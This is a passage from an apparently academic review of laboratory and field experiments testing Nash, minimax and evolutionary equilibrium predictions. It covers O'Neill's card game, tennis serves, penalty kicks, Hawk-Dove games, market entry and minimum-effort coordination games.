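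The proportions varied too. Walker and Wooders list how often each of O'Neill's 50 subjects showed the Joker. A player mixing at equilibrium would have about a 96 per cent chance of showing it between 32 and 52 times in 105 rounds. Fourteen subjects fell outside that range, including one who showed it 17 times and another who showed it 76 times. The opponent of the player who showed it 76 times won 83 per cent of rounds when showing a Joker and 21 per cent when showing a number card, yet showed the Joker in only a third of rounds.

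At equilibrium, a player should win equally often with each card. Walker and Wooders tested this for all 50 subjects and rejected it for 10 at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce two or three rejections. They also counted runs, which are unbroken sequences of the same choice. A random ordering of 42 Jokers and 63 other cards has about 51 runs on average, and a player with many more is switching too often. They rejected randomness for 15 of the 50 subjects, 13 of whom had too many runs.

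Brown and Rosenthal concluded that players evidently did not believe their opponents were playing minimax, since they responded to those opponents' past moves. They also concluded that players got no closer to minimax with experience. The second conclusion is more damaging to the view that people learn equilibrium, although 105 rounds gave the players little time to learn.

In the 1991 reply, O'Neill called the minimax argument "the most basic idea in game theory". *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) places O'Neill among those who accept that statistical tests can reject the exact predictions but argue that the predictions still roughly describe how people play. This is a reasonable defence of the averages, since with enough data even a trivial difference from 40 per cent becomes statistically significant. It is a weaker defence of the predictions for individual behaviour,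 since one player showed the Joker 76 times.

Some of the switching probably occurs because people are generally bad at producing random sequences. When asked to, they alternate too often and avoid long runs. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu compared this task with a game of matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Playing against someone seems to make people less predictable, but not random. According to the slides, tests rejected the hypothesis of independent, evenly weighted choices for 80 per cent of subjects who tried to imitate 150 coin tosses, 65 per cent of those who wrote down 150 choices for the game in advance, and 40 per cent of those who played round by round.

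### Larger games, smaller games and unequal payoffs

Rapoport and Richard Boebel tested a game with five actions per player in 1992. Ten pairs played 240 rounds, switching roles and opponents halfway through. The equilibrium probabilities are 3/8 for one action, 1/4 for another and 1/8 for each of the remaining three. Mookherjee and Sopher count this experiment among those in which play departed substantially from equilibrium. They also note that raising the stakes made little difference in some of these studies, and suggest that players departed from equilibrium because the games were too complicated for them, not because they lacked motivation.

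Play was closer to equilibrium in a much simpler game. *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game* (Mookherjee and Sopher, 1994) compared two groups of ten pairs. Players in one group had no information about their opponents' moves, and there was evidence that their earlier experience with each action affected what they did next. Players in the other group could see their opponents' past choices and payoffs, and their choices were considerably closer to independent draws from a fixed mixture. This suggests that knowing about the opponent helps people play unpredictably, which would be surprising if they simply repeated whatever had paid well.

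But it is particularly easy to look like an equilibrium player in matching pennies. In equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time, which people might do anyway to be unpredictable, without ever having thought about equilibrium. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to use a game whose equilibrium isn't an even split, or change the payoffs in a way that affects only one player's equilibrium mixture.

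Jack Ochs did this in 1995 with the following game, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Ochs set X to 1, 4 or 9. If the column player chooses Right with probability r, the row player earns X(1 − r) on average from Up and r from Down. These are equal when r = X/(X + 1), so the equilibrium probability of Right is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9. The column player's payoffs don't depend on X, and they make that player indifferent only if the row player chooses Up half the time. So raising X from 1 to 9 should change how often the column player chooses Right, but not how often the row player chooses Up.

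Sixteen subjects played each game for 56 to 64 rounds, with random matching and fixed roles. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) report that row players chose Up more often when X was larger, contrary to the prediction. Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber later ran a similar game in which Up could pay 90 and every other prize was 10. The equilibrium probability of Up was again 0.5, but row players chose it between 61 and 68 per cent of the time in all six sessions.

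Risk aversion cannot explain this result on its own. The column player can receive only two payoffs, so their attitude to risk does not change the point at which they are indifferent, and the row player's equilibrium probability of choosing Up stays at one-half. Caution cannot explain the result either. When X is above 1, the game is no longer constant-sum, and the row player's safest strategy differs from the equilibrium one. With X = 9, the safest strategy is to choose Up one time in ten, which guarantees an average payoff of 0.9, the same as in equilibrium. The subjects instead chose Up more often than they would have under either strategy. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players make errors, does predict a shift towards Up.

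Ochs's result is more troubling for Nash equilibrium than Brown and Rosenthal's. Players who switch too often can still mix in the right proportions, but in Ochs's experiment the average proportions changed when, in equilibrium, they should have stayed the same.

Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001), in *Does Minimax Work?*, found support for minimax in two-person zero-sum games. Shachat and colleagues cite the paper, along with O'Neill's, as evidence that the theory is roughly right even where tests reject its exact predictions. But Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, lists it among experiments in which individual behaviour was quite inconsistent with minimax. Both descriptions can be accurate if the first refers to average play and the second to individuals.

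### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Walker and Wooders suspected that laboratory subjects lacked practice. Someone can learn the rules of poker in a few minutes and still play badly, and an hour in a laboratory may not be long enough to become good at being unpredictable. They therefore studied professional tennis players, who have years of practice and much to gain from winning.

They treated each point as a small constant-sum game. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver guesses a side. In their illustrative example, the server's chances of winning the point are:

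| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve right | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65 per cent of points whether serving left or right. Researchers can test for equilibrium in real matches by checking whether a server wins equally often on each side, which must hold at any mixed equilibrium. If one side won more often, the server should use it more, and the receiver should start guarding it. The test does not require researchers to calculate the correct mixture of serves, which they cannot do because they cannot observe the receiver's guesses or the true probabilities.

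Walker and Wooders studied 3,026 first serves to the left or right in ten tennis matches, nearly all of them finals. They divided each match into four games according to who was serving and from which side of the court, for 40 games in total. Servers won 64 per cent of points after serving left and 65 per cent after serving right. Tests at the 5 per cent level rejected equal winning rates in only one of the 40 games, compared with the two expected by chance. A combined test showed that the data were entirely consistent with equal winning rates, whereas the same test overwhelmingly rejected equal rates for O'Neill's students.

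These players still switched sides too often for their choices to be random. Walker and Wooders rejected randomness in five of the 40 games and for all 40 together, though the departures were smaller than in O'Neill's data.

The test of winning rates could have missed fairly large mistakes. Suppose that, in the example above, every receiver guessed left half the time instead of two-thirds of the time. Servers would then win 68.5 per cent of points on the left and 61 per cent on the right, a difference they could exploit. Walker and Wooders calculated that their combined test would detect this with probability 0.58. If receivers guessed left only 40 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.98. So the result rules out large, widespread errors by receivers, but not moderate ones.

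Larger samples mostly supported the original finding. Okano reports that a 2007 study by Shih-Hsun Hsu, Chen-Ying Huang and Cheng-Tao Tang used a broader set of tennis data and found equal winning rates and no dependence on earlier serves. *Nash at Wimbledon* used about half a million serves, enough to detect much smaller differences. Men's winning rates fitted the theory well, and women's fitted less well, especially on first serves, though the women came far closer to equilibrium over 150,000 serves than O'Neill's students had.

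Penalty kicks in football have an advantage over tennis serves because researchers can see both players' choices. The kicker chooses a side, and the goalkeeper usually has to commit to one at the same time. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that players' chances of success were statistically the same on each side and that their choices did not depend on earlier kicks. This independence is less surprising than it would be in tennis, because penalties are rare and different people often take them, so players have fewer chances to fall into a pattern.

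### Professionals in the laboratory

The field studies did not show whether these professionals had a general ability to randomise or were just very good at their own sport. In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers play games in the laboratory. One game had the same structure as a penalty kick, with payoffs based on actual success rates. The professionals played very close to equilibrium, and their choices did not depend on past ones, while college students played far from equilibrium.

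They then had the professionals play O'Neill's game. The average frequencies were 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 per cent, against predictions of 40, 20, 20 and 20. Tests rejected the equilibrium mixture for only about 5 per cent of individual players, as expected by chance. If this result held generally, the earlier failures would be due more to the use of undergraduates as subjects than to a fault in Nash equilibrium.

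Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tested how general this result was. They recruited students, professional poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, and 32 people from three American professional soccer teams, nearly all of them players. They used O'Neill's game and a simpler game called Hide and Seek, in which each player shows a red or a black card and should choose red two-thirds of the time. Subjects played 150 rounds and switched roles halfway through.

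In Hide and Seek, students chose red 61 per cent of the time and poker players 56 per cent, which is closer to an even split than to the equilibrium. Tests rejected the equilibrium proportion for more than half of the individuals in each group. The game has only two actions, so these results count against the idea that people fail because a game has too many. In O'Neill's game, the averages were within a few percentage points of the prediction, as they had been in 1987, but tests rejected the equilibrium mixture for roughly 20 to 45 per cent of individuals. The footballers' averages were further from equilibrium than the students'.

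Levitt and colleagues thought that the professionals had not recognised the laboratory game as similar to their own. They asked 12 of the footballers whether it reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalties. They asked the other 20 directly about penalties, and only five gave a clear yes. Of the players questioned, 44 per cent also said that they always did the same thing when taking a penalty, which suggests that many professional footballers are not experts in mixing.

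Their replication differed from the earlier study in several ways. The Spanish footballers had played 200 rounds in a single role, in a university laboratory. The Americans played 75 rounds in each role against teammates in their own locker rooms, without screens to hide the backs of their cards, and there were too few goalkeepers to put one in every pair. Levitt and colleagues said they did not know which of these differences mattered, if any. Their results show that professional experience is not enough by itself to produce equilibrium play, but not why the Spanish players did so well.

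*Does Experience Teach?* (Wooders, 2010) re-examined the Spanish data and questioned whether the professionals had done so well. Their mixtures changed during the session, and their frequencies in the first half were negatively correlated with those in the second. Someone who showed a card too often early on tended to show it too rarely later. This brings a player's overall average close to equilibrium, but a player who draws each card independently does not compensate for earlier excesses. The professionals' averages may therefore be partly the result of balancing their choices over the session rather than randomising.

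### Why players miss the equilibrium

If people deviate from equilibrium only because they cannot randomise, giving them a randomising device should solve the problem. In experiments that do this, a player divides, say, 100 choices between the available actions, and a computer shuffles them and draws one. According to the slides, deviations from equilibrium became small but remained significant, and about a tenth of players put all their choices on one action. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, elicited mixtures directly in O'Neill's game and still found that players' choices did not match minimax. So some players do not intend to mix in the equilibrium proportions, or do not intend to mix at all.

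People may have little reason to mix their choices as equilibrium requires, since every mixture earns the same against an opponent who is already at equilibrium. To test what people do in that position, Shachat and colleagues had thirty students play one another in a game with the same equilibrium as Hide and Seek. After 23 rounds, the experimenters secretly replaced each opponent with a computer that played the equilibrium mixture, choosing one action two-thirds of the time. Over the last 100 of 200 rounds, tests rejected the two-thirds proportion for 6 of the 15 row players and 14 of the 15 column players. The researchers estimated that, in the long run, subjects would split their choices evenly more than half the time and use the equilibrium mixture less than 17 per cent of the time.

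Levitt and colleagues gave some of their poker players a stronger incentive to play the equilibrium by matching them against a computer. It began at equilibrium and then tried to exploit any predictable behaviour, and the players were told this. They still deviated from the equilibrium probabilities, but won almost as often as they would have by following them. Because they switched roles halfway through, equilibrium play would have won half of all rounds on average. They won 49.6 per cent in Hide and Seek and 48.5 per cent in O'Neill's game.

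The players also failed to take full advantage of another version of the computer, which chose all actions equally often. The best reply would have won 75 per cent of rounds in Hide and Seek, but players won only 50.9 per cent. In O'Neill's game they came closer, winning 57.5 per cent when the best reply would have won 62.5 per cent. They moved towards a best reply slowly and incompletely, which is closer to what a learning model would predict than to either equilibrium or perfect optimisation.

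Discussion seems to help people play as equilibrium requires. Okano had students in Tokyo play O'Neill's game either individually or in teams of two who could talk before each choice. The data covered 18 pairs of opponents in each condition over 132 rounds. Average play was close to equilibrium in both conditions, but only the teams won equally often with each action. Individuals sometimes kept losing with the same card, which the teams seem to have been better at noticing. Contrary to equilibrium, the choices of both individuals and teams still depended on earlier rounds.

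Supporters of equilibrium can conclude that it is a good first guess about average play in constant-sum games, particularly among experts at a familiar task. They can add that opponents rarely exploit the patterns that statisticians find. If each player's expectations about the other are correct on average, beliefs are in a sense in equilibrium even though neither player randomises. Critics can reply that this claim is much weaker than Nash's, that individuals often use the wrong proportions, and that neither Brown and Rosenthal nor Levitt and colleagues found play converging to equilibrium as sessions went on. By Foster and Young's definitions, the laboratory evidence supports something like convergence in time average, but only for groups of subjects and only in some games. It does not support convergence in behaviour.

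Nash's mass-action interpretation does not reconcile these results with equilibrium, because it depends on players meeting random opponents, and O'Neill's subjects faced the same opponent for all 105 rounds. One player showed the Joker 76 times and another showed it 17 times, but each had a different opponent, so the two frequencies did not average out for either opponent.

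## Do groups of players settle where evolutionary theory predicts?

The economist Daniel Friedman tested evolutionary theory in the laboratory on groups whose members met many different opponents. In *Equilibrium in evolutionary games* (1996), he reported 26 sessions with 6 to 24 players each and concluded that groups typically converge to a Nash equilibrium that is also an evolutionary equilibrium. Bouchez and Friedman later summarised the results of more than 300 runs.

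### Three types of game

Students played 60 to 200 rounds in a session, divided into runs of 10 to 16 rounds. The game and procedures stayed the same within a run. Before the next run, the experimenters visibly changed the payoffs or the players, so each run was a new test of whether a group would settle. Some runs used random matching and others mean matching. In some runs, the screen also showed how the whole opposing population had chosen in earlier rounds. Without this information, players knew only their own past choices and payoffs.

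Most of the games had two actions. If a share p of the population plays the first action, its advantage over the second is

D(p) = a(1 − p) − bp,

where a is the first action's advantage when everyone else plays the second, and b is the second action's advantage when everyone else plays the first. The graph of D is a straight line, so apart from borderline cases there are only three types of game:

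| Type | a and b | Evolutionary prediction for one population | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both positive | each action does better when it is rare, so play moves to the mixture p = a/(a + b) | Hawk-Dove (a = 4, b = 2) |
| 2 | both negative | each action does better when it is common, so play moves to all-first or all-second, and a/(a + b) is the boundary between them | stag hunt (a = −3, b = −2) |
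| 3 | opposite signs | one action is dominant and takes over | prisoner's dilemma |

With one population, only type 2 separates the two concepts, because its mixture is a Nash equilibrium but not an evolutionary one.

### How close counts as settled?

Bouchez and Friedman defined a behavioural equilibrium as a state in which the number of players choosing each action was almost constant. They took the median number over a run or half-run and averaged the group's distance from it across rounds. An average distance of less than one player counted as a tight equilibrium, and less than two as a loose one. To test for a Nash equilibrium, they instead measured the distance from the predicted number, such as eight Hawks out of twelve players.

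In the second halves of runs, more than 98 per cent of groups reached a loose behavioural equilibrium and more than 70 per cent reached a tight one. About 79 per cent of the loose equilibria were also loose Nash equilibria, and 84 per cent of those were evolutionary equilibria. Groups therefore reached an evolutionary equilibrium in about 65 per cent of all second halves (0.98 × 0.79 × 0.84). Groups settled most reliably when one action was dominant, reaching a tight equilibrium in over 95 per cent of half-runs, compared with 55 per cent in type 1 games.

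The loose standard is very easy to meet. If twelve people chose by tossing coins, the number of Hawks would differ from six by 1.35 on average, and the group would usually count as settled even though nobody was responding to anything. The Nash test is harder to pass by chance. In Hawk-Dove the coin-tossers would be 2.2 players away from the predicted eight on average, but over a half-run of five rounds they would still pass about a third of the time. Twelve people who all mixed perfectly, however, would often fail the tight standard, because their average distance from eight Hawks would be 1.27.

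The Hawk-Dove results depend heavily on how close play must come to an equilibrium to count as having converged. Oprea and colleagues report that in Friedman's one-population runs, play converged to within two players of the mixed equilibrium in almost seven-eighths of cases, but to within one player in less than a third. With two populations, play came within one player of the predicted all-Hawk, all-Dove split in only 14 per cent of cases, and stayed within two players of the unstable mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent.

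Short runs help explain the second result. A half-run lasts only five to eight rounds, so a group slowly leaving an unstable equilibrium looks much like one staying there. Bouchez and Friedman thought many of the type 2 groups near the mixture were drifting away from it. Here the short runs made Nash equilibrium look better and evolutionary theory worse.

The same difficulty arose in a game between buyers and sellers whose only equilibrium is mixed. In the first session, play seemed to spiral away from equilibrium in one run, circle it twice in the next, drift weakly towards it in a third and perhaps spiral inwards in a fourth. Each run lasted ten rounds, too few to tell which of these patterns would have continued.

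In a harder test, Bouchez and Friedman added a third action, Bourgeois, to Hawk-Dove. Its payoffs are those of someone who plays Hawk when they already hold the prize and Dove otherwise, with each case equally likely. A population of two-thirds Hawks and one-third Doves is still a Nash equilibrium. A newcomer who plays Bourgeois earns 4/3 against this mixture, the same as everyone else, but earns 4 against another Bourgeois player, compared with 8/3 on average for the mixture. Bourgeois should therefore spread until everyone plays it.

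Groups loosely settled in 41 of 46 half-runs of this game. Play was near all-Bourgeois in only eight of these, and never near the mixture of Hawks and Doves. Bouchez and Friedman considered this evidence sparse but consistent with evolutionary theory, since the only equilibrium that groups reached was the stable one. But in the other 33 settled half-runs, play was not close to either equilibrium.

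Groups generally converged faster under mean matching, and when players could see the history. Most of the slow and incomplete convergence in type 1 games occurred with random matching and no history. Both treatments make it easier to see which action earns more, so we would expect this result if people move towards that action. The exception was games with a dominant action, where the few failures to converge occurred more often under mean matching.

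### Who plays Hawk?

If eight of twelve players choose Hawk, everyone may be choosing it two-thirds of the time, or eight people may always choose it and four never do. Friedman found behavior closer to the second case, with some players consistently picking Hawk and others Dove, much as in Nash's mass-action interpretation.

Friedman connected this with an idea that the game theorist John Harsanyi called purification. If each player has a small private reason to prefer one action, such as a slight taste for risk, that preference decides what they do at the mixed equilibrium, where the money payoffs are equal. The population can then have the equilibrium shares without anyone randomising, so there is no need to explain why an indifferent person would choose Hawk exactly two-thirds of the time.

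Evolutionary models assume that people ignore their influence on others, so they fit groups smaller than six poorly. In some prisoner's dilemma sessions, the experimenters split players into groups of two or four for some of the runs. Players in these groups sometimes gave up the higher payoff from defecting, apparently to encourage others to cooperate, and did so more often in the smaller groups. This was much less common in sessions where groups stayed larger than six.

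### Sorting in market entry games

Learning, like private preferences, can lead people to specialise, even if everyone starts out identical. Duffy and Hopkins (2004) tested this in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* with a game in which six players each decide whether to enter a market. Staying out always pays $8. Entering pays 8 + 2(2.1 − m) dollars, where m is the number who enter, so each entrant earns $8.20 if two enter but only $6.20 if three do.

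In a pure equilibrium, two players always enter and four always stay out. There is also a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone enters with probability 0.22, and there are others in which only some players mix. Duffy and Hopkins proved that both reinforcement learning and stochastic fictitious play lead in the long run to a pure equilibrium, or very close to one. If one player happens to enter more often, entry becomes less attractive to the rest. As they enter less, entry becomes more profitable for the first player, so the players sort themselves into steady entrants and people who stay out.

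One-population Hawk-Dove under mean matching has a similar structure, with Hawk corresponding to entry. The one-population evolutionary model predicts the total number of people playing Hawk, while a model of individual learning also predicts that some people will settle on Hawk and keep playing it.

Earlier market entry experiments had found that total entry was close to equilibrium but that individual behavior did not fit any equilibrium. Many of these experiments were poorly suited to testing long-run predictions. One kept the game constant for only 20 rounds, and another lasted 100 rounds but kept changing the market's capacity. *The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting in market entry* (2015) reports that total entry usually adjusts quickly, while sorting occurs only in the long run.

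Duffy and Hopkins ran nine sessions, each with a fixed group of six students who played 100 rounds. In three sessions, players learned only their own payoffs and did not know they were in a game. In another three, they knew the payoff rule and saw how many people had entered. In the remaining three, they also saw what each player had done.

Players who could see individual choices sorted most clearly. One group stayed in a pure equilibrium from round 54 to the end, and another from round 85. The third was in one only from round 63 to round 69, although four of its six members had settled on a single action by the last ten rounds. Groups whose players saw only their own payoffs came close to sorting, but only near the end. Groups whose players saw the total number of entrants were slower still. In the last ten rounds, four players in each of these groups entered at least sometimes, and the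 average number of entrants ranged from 2.1 to 3.0.

These results support the learning models' prediction about where play ends up, but not their prediction about the effect of information. Neither model uses the identities of the entrants, so showing them to players should have made no difference. It may have mattered because players tried to build reputations as entrants to keep others out. Duffy and Hopkins found one clear example, in which three players competed for two places and their average payoff fell to $6.20 over ten rounds before one gave up, but they found little sign of this elsewhere. The differences in speed are also somewhat uncertain, because there were only three sessions per treatment and the equilibrium payoffs of entrants and non-entrants differed by only 20 cents.

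### Hawk-Dove in continuous time

Oprea and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid the short runs that had made Friedman's Hawk-Dove results hard to interpret. Players could switch between Hawk and Dove at any time during a two-minute period, and payoffs accumulated continuously. Two Hawks earned nothing, and two Doves earned 9 each. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 15 and the Dove 3. The mixed equilibrium was again two-thirds Hawks.

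Each of the eight sessions had ten periods with one population and ten with two, in one order or the other. Seven sessions had 12 players and one had 10. The instructions mentioned both ways of matching, but players were never told which was being used, and their screens looked the same. They are therefore unlikely to have changed their behaviour because they had worked out what the experimenters expected.

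With one population, the average share of Hawks reached about two-thirds within a few seconds and stayed near there. With two populations, it also rose to two-thirds or higher, but then fell about halfway towards the predicted 50 per cent. By the end of a period, the two groups' shares of Hawks differed by an estimated 60 percentage points. When the same two groups played as one population, their shares differed by 23 points, close to the 21 points expected if everyone randomised independently.

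The separation is striking because, at a pure equilibrium, everyone in one group earns 15 and everyone in the other earns 3. It was incomplete, however. On average, one player in the Hawk group and one or two in the Dove group chose the wrong action for that equilibrium. Hawk play also surged at the start of later two-population periods, which Oprea and colleagues interpreted as possible vendettas between the groups.

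The experimenters assigned everyone's initial action at random to test whether starting points determine which group becomes the Hawks. If one group starts above two-thirds Hawks and the other starts below, the first should become all Hawk under any dynamics in which the better-paying action becomes more common. When the random start favoured the same group as the previous period's result, that group ended up more hawkish again in 17 of 19 periods. When it favoured the other group, the result reversed in 11 of 20. Starting points mattered, but so did the previous result. Players apparently carried a convention from one period to the next, so the ten periods in a session were not independent tests.

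Individual players specialised less completely than purification would suggest. In the 2010 version of the paper, Oprea and colleagues defined a specialist as a player who spent at least 80 per cent of a period on one action. By the last five periods of each treatment, about half the players were specialists, most of them playing Hawk. With one population, players who preferred Dove typically chose it less than 65 per cent of the time. At any moment in these periods, only about 60 per cent of players were choosing the better-paying action, but the two actions paid almost the same.

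Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, repeated the test with 144 students and the same payoffs. Each session had two groups of twelve, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups before every 210-second period so players could not easily carry a convention over. With two separate populations, the difference between the groups' shares of Hawks averaged 93 percentage points over the last minute. This supports the evolutionary prediction much more strongly than the earlier experiment did.

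They also varied how much of each player's payoff came from matches with the other group. If one group has extra Hawks, matches within that group make Hawk less profitable there, while matches between groups make Hawk less profitable for the other group. The groups should therefore remain alike while between-group matches have less than half the weight, and begin to separate above that. With weights of 0, 20 and 40 per cent, the groups' shares of Hawks never differed by more than 13 percentage points, although both groups had somewhat fewer Hawks than predicted. At 60 per cent, the groups separated clearly in three of the six sessions. At 80 per cent, where separation should have been complete, the difference was between 70 and 95 points in five sessions and 45 in the sixth.

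These results may depend on how much players can see. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) point out in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* that both continuous-time experiments made it easy to tell which action earned more against the whole opposing population. They analysed what happens if some people instead rely on a few past encounters. Suppose nearly all buyers play Hawk and nearly all sellers play Dove. A seller who looks at only one or two buyers may happen to see a rare Dove and switch to Hawk. For some payoffs and sample sizes, enough such switches occur to move both groups away from the pure equilibrium and towards a stable mixture.

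Arigapudi and colleagues therefore predict that two populations could keep mixing if players saw only their own opponent's choices. This could help explain why Friedman's two-population groups stayed near the mixture, since some of them had random matching and no history. The short runs could also explain it.

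## When a game has several equilibria, which one do groups reach?

In one-population Hawk-Dove, every starting point that includes both strategies leads to the same mixture. A coordination game, in which players do best by matching one another, usually has several stable outcomes, such as all-high and all-low in the stag hunt. Both are strict equilibria, meaning that anyone who changed alone would earn less. Either outcome is consistent with Nash equilibrium, but researchers can usually use an adjustment rule to predict which one a group will reach if they know where it starts. The rule does not explain the starting point, so they have to measure people's first choices or predict them with another theory.

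### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort level from 1 to 7 in each round. Each student earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Any effort level that everyone shares is a strict equilibrium, because a player who alone raises effort by a step pays 10 cents for no gain, and one who lowers it by a step saves 10 cents but loses 20.

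In the first round, 31 per cent of students chose effort level 7, 32 per cent chose 5 and only 2 per cent chose 1. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent had reached 1, the worst of the seven equilibria for everyone. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84 per cent chose 7 immediately and 96 per cent did by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent reached 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the payoffs but had difficulty because they didn't know what the others would do.

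The same students then played the costly version in pairs. With a fixed partner, 90 per cent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. With a new partner each round, efforts showed no clear trend. Nash equilibrium does not explain this difference, since two players face the same payoff table and the same seven equilibria as sixteen.

A simple calculation suggests why group size matters. Suppose the other players choose only 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays more on average than choosing 1 if there is a better than even chance that all the others choose 7. A single partner needs to be only slightly more likely than not to choose 7, but if there are fifteen others who choose independently, each must be more than 95 per cent likely to choose it.

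### The median game

In a second set of experiments, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, made payoffs depend on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Nine students played together, and in the main version each earned

0.60 + 0.10M − 0.05(M − e)²,

where M is the median and e is the student's own effort. Everyone again prefers all-7 to any other equilibrium, but one cautious player can no longer ruin it for the rest.

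In the first round, the most common choices were 4 and 5, and nobody chose less than 3. The experimenters ran 27 series of this game and two variants, 195 rounds in all, and the median never changed within a series. With three minor exceptions, every student ended up choosing the first-round median. All six groups that began with the main version settled at 4 or 5, below the efficient level.

This evidence that the starting point selects the equilibrium may be weaker than it looks because, as the economist Omar Al-Ubaydli points out, a group's first median and its later ones may both reflect the people in it. Cautious players, for example, could choose low efforts in every round because of their caution rather than because they started low.

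The order in which some groups played the games helps separate the two explanations. Three groups played the main version, then a variant that paid nothing to anyone who missed the median, then the main version again. One group settled at 4, then 7, then 7, another at 5, then 7, then 7, and the third at 5 throughout. In two of the three groups, the same people with the same payoffs reached a better equilibrium after the variant had set a better precedent. Differences between groups cannot explain that change, though three groups are a small sample.

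Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found another way to change the outcome in 1993, when they auctioned nine places in the median game to 18 students before each round. In all eight groups, bidders pushed the price so high that they could recover it only if everyone chose 7, and play converged to that outcome within three to five rounds. This may be partly because the auction selected the most optimistic players. Players could also infer from the price that the others planned to choose a high effort, since nobody should pay that much and then choose a low one. Players who simply repeated whatever had paid well would not make this inference.

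### Crawford's two explanations

*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) showed that evolutionary stability accounts for much of this pattern. Suppose everyone in the minimum game chooses 7 and earns $1.30, and then one player drops to 6. That player now earns $1.20, which is less than before but more than the $1.10 everyone else now earns. If strategies spread when they earn more than others, 6 will spread, and the same thing can happen at every step down to 1. Everyone choosing 1 is therefore the only evolutionarily stable outcome, even though all seven equilibria are strict.

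In the median game, one player who drops from 7 to 6 leaves the median at 7 and earns $1.25 while the others still earn $1.30. The lower effort does not spread, so all seven equilibria are stable. They are also stable in the minimum game when players get a new partner each round, provided there are at least four players to draw from. Crawford's analysis therefore matches the collapse in large groups, the lack of a clear trend in changing pairs and the persistence of the first median.

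It does not explain why the first player would drop from 7 to 6. In biology a mutation can harm its carrier, but a student who expects the others to choose 7 has no reason to give up 10 cents. Crawford answered that people choose their efforts but not their beliefs. Some will expect a lower minimum than others do, and their pessimism has the same effect as mutations.

Crawford turned this idea into an adaptive model in 1995. As Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, sets it out, a player's effort after the first round is

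xᵢₜ = βyₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + ζᵢₜ.

Here xᵢₜ is player i's effort in round t, and yₜ₋₁ is the group's minimum or median effort in the previous round. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how far players move towards yₜ₋₁. The last term, ζᵢₜ, is a random difference in how each player interprets what has happened, and its typical size shrinks as players learn to predict one another.

Without the random term, the minimum could never fall. Players above it would move towards it without passing it, and everyone would converge on the first-round minimum. But in the experiment it fell in 9 of the 13 rounds in which it was not already at 1. The random term explains this because only one player has to go too low. If 14 players each have an 8 per cent chance of choosing less than the current minimum, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.92¹⁴, or 69 per cent, which matches the observed rate.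 The minimum rises only if everyone at the bottom moves up in the same round and nobody else falls to the old minimum. This happened in only one of the 102 costly large-group rounds. In the median game, differences above and below the median tend to cancel.

The model also gives an approximate formula for the average effort at which a group finally settles:

α₀ + βμS.

The first term is the average initial effort. S is the sum of the spread of beliefs over all rounds, and μ depends on which statistic determines payoffs. It is −1.74 for the lowest effort among 15 players and zero for the median. For the large minimum game, Crawford estimated α₀ = 5.45 and β = 0.25, with S very unlikely to be below 10. If S is at least 10, the predicted final effort is at most 5.45 − 4.35 = 1.10. In the main median game the second term is zero, so the predicted average stays at its starting level of about 4.75.

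Crawford estimated these values from the same experiments that the model explains, so the close match is not an independent prediction. The direction of the drift is a more general result because it follows from μ. The model also implies that the first median persisted perfectly in the median games partly by luck. In the main version, the first median should account for only 46 per cent of the variation in final medians.

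Simon Anderson, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tried a static explanation instead. They showed that the minimum game has only one quantal response equilibrium for a given level of error, and that players choose lower efforts in it when groups are larger or effort costs more. Nash equilibrium does not predict either effect. But players at a quantal response equilibrium keep making errors, while most of the groups in these experiments settled on a single effort level.

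### Thresholds and learning rules

A dynamic also has to specify how quickly people respond. In *Selection Dynamics, Asymptotic Stability, and Adaptive Behavior*, Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1994) compared a rule in which everyone immediately plays the best response to the previous round with a rule in which inertia makes people adjust only partially. The rule with inertia predicted more accurately which equilibria groups reached.

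Inertia can affect whether play converges to an equilibrium, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best response to a median of M is 12 − 2M, so the equilibrium is 4. If the median is 5 and everyone responds immediately, the next median is 2 and the one after that is 8, so play moves away from equilibrium. If people move only a quarter of the way to the best response, the median goes from 5 to 4.25 and then to 4.06. The equilibrium is therefore unstable when people adjust fully and stable when they adjust by a quarter. In the minimum game, students above the minimum also moved only part of the way down on average.

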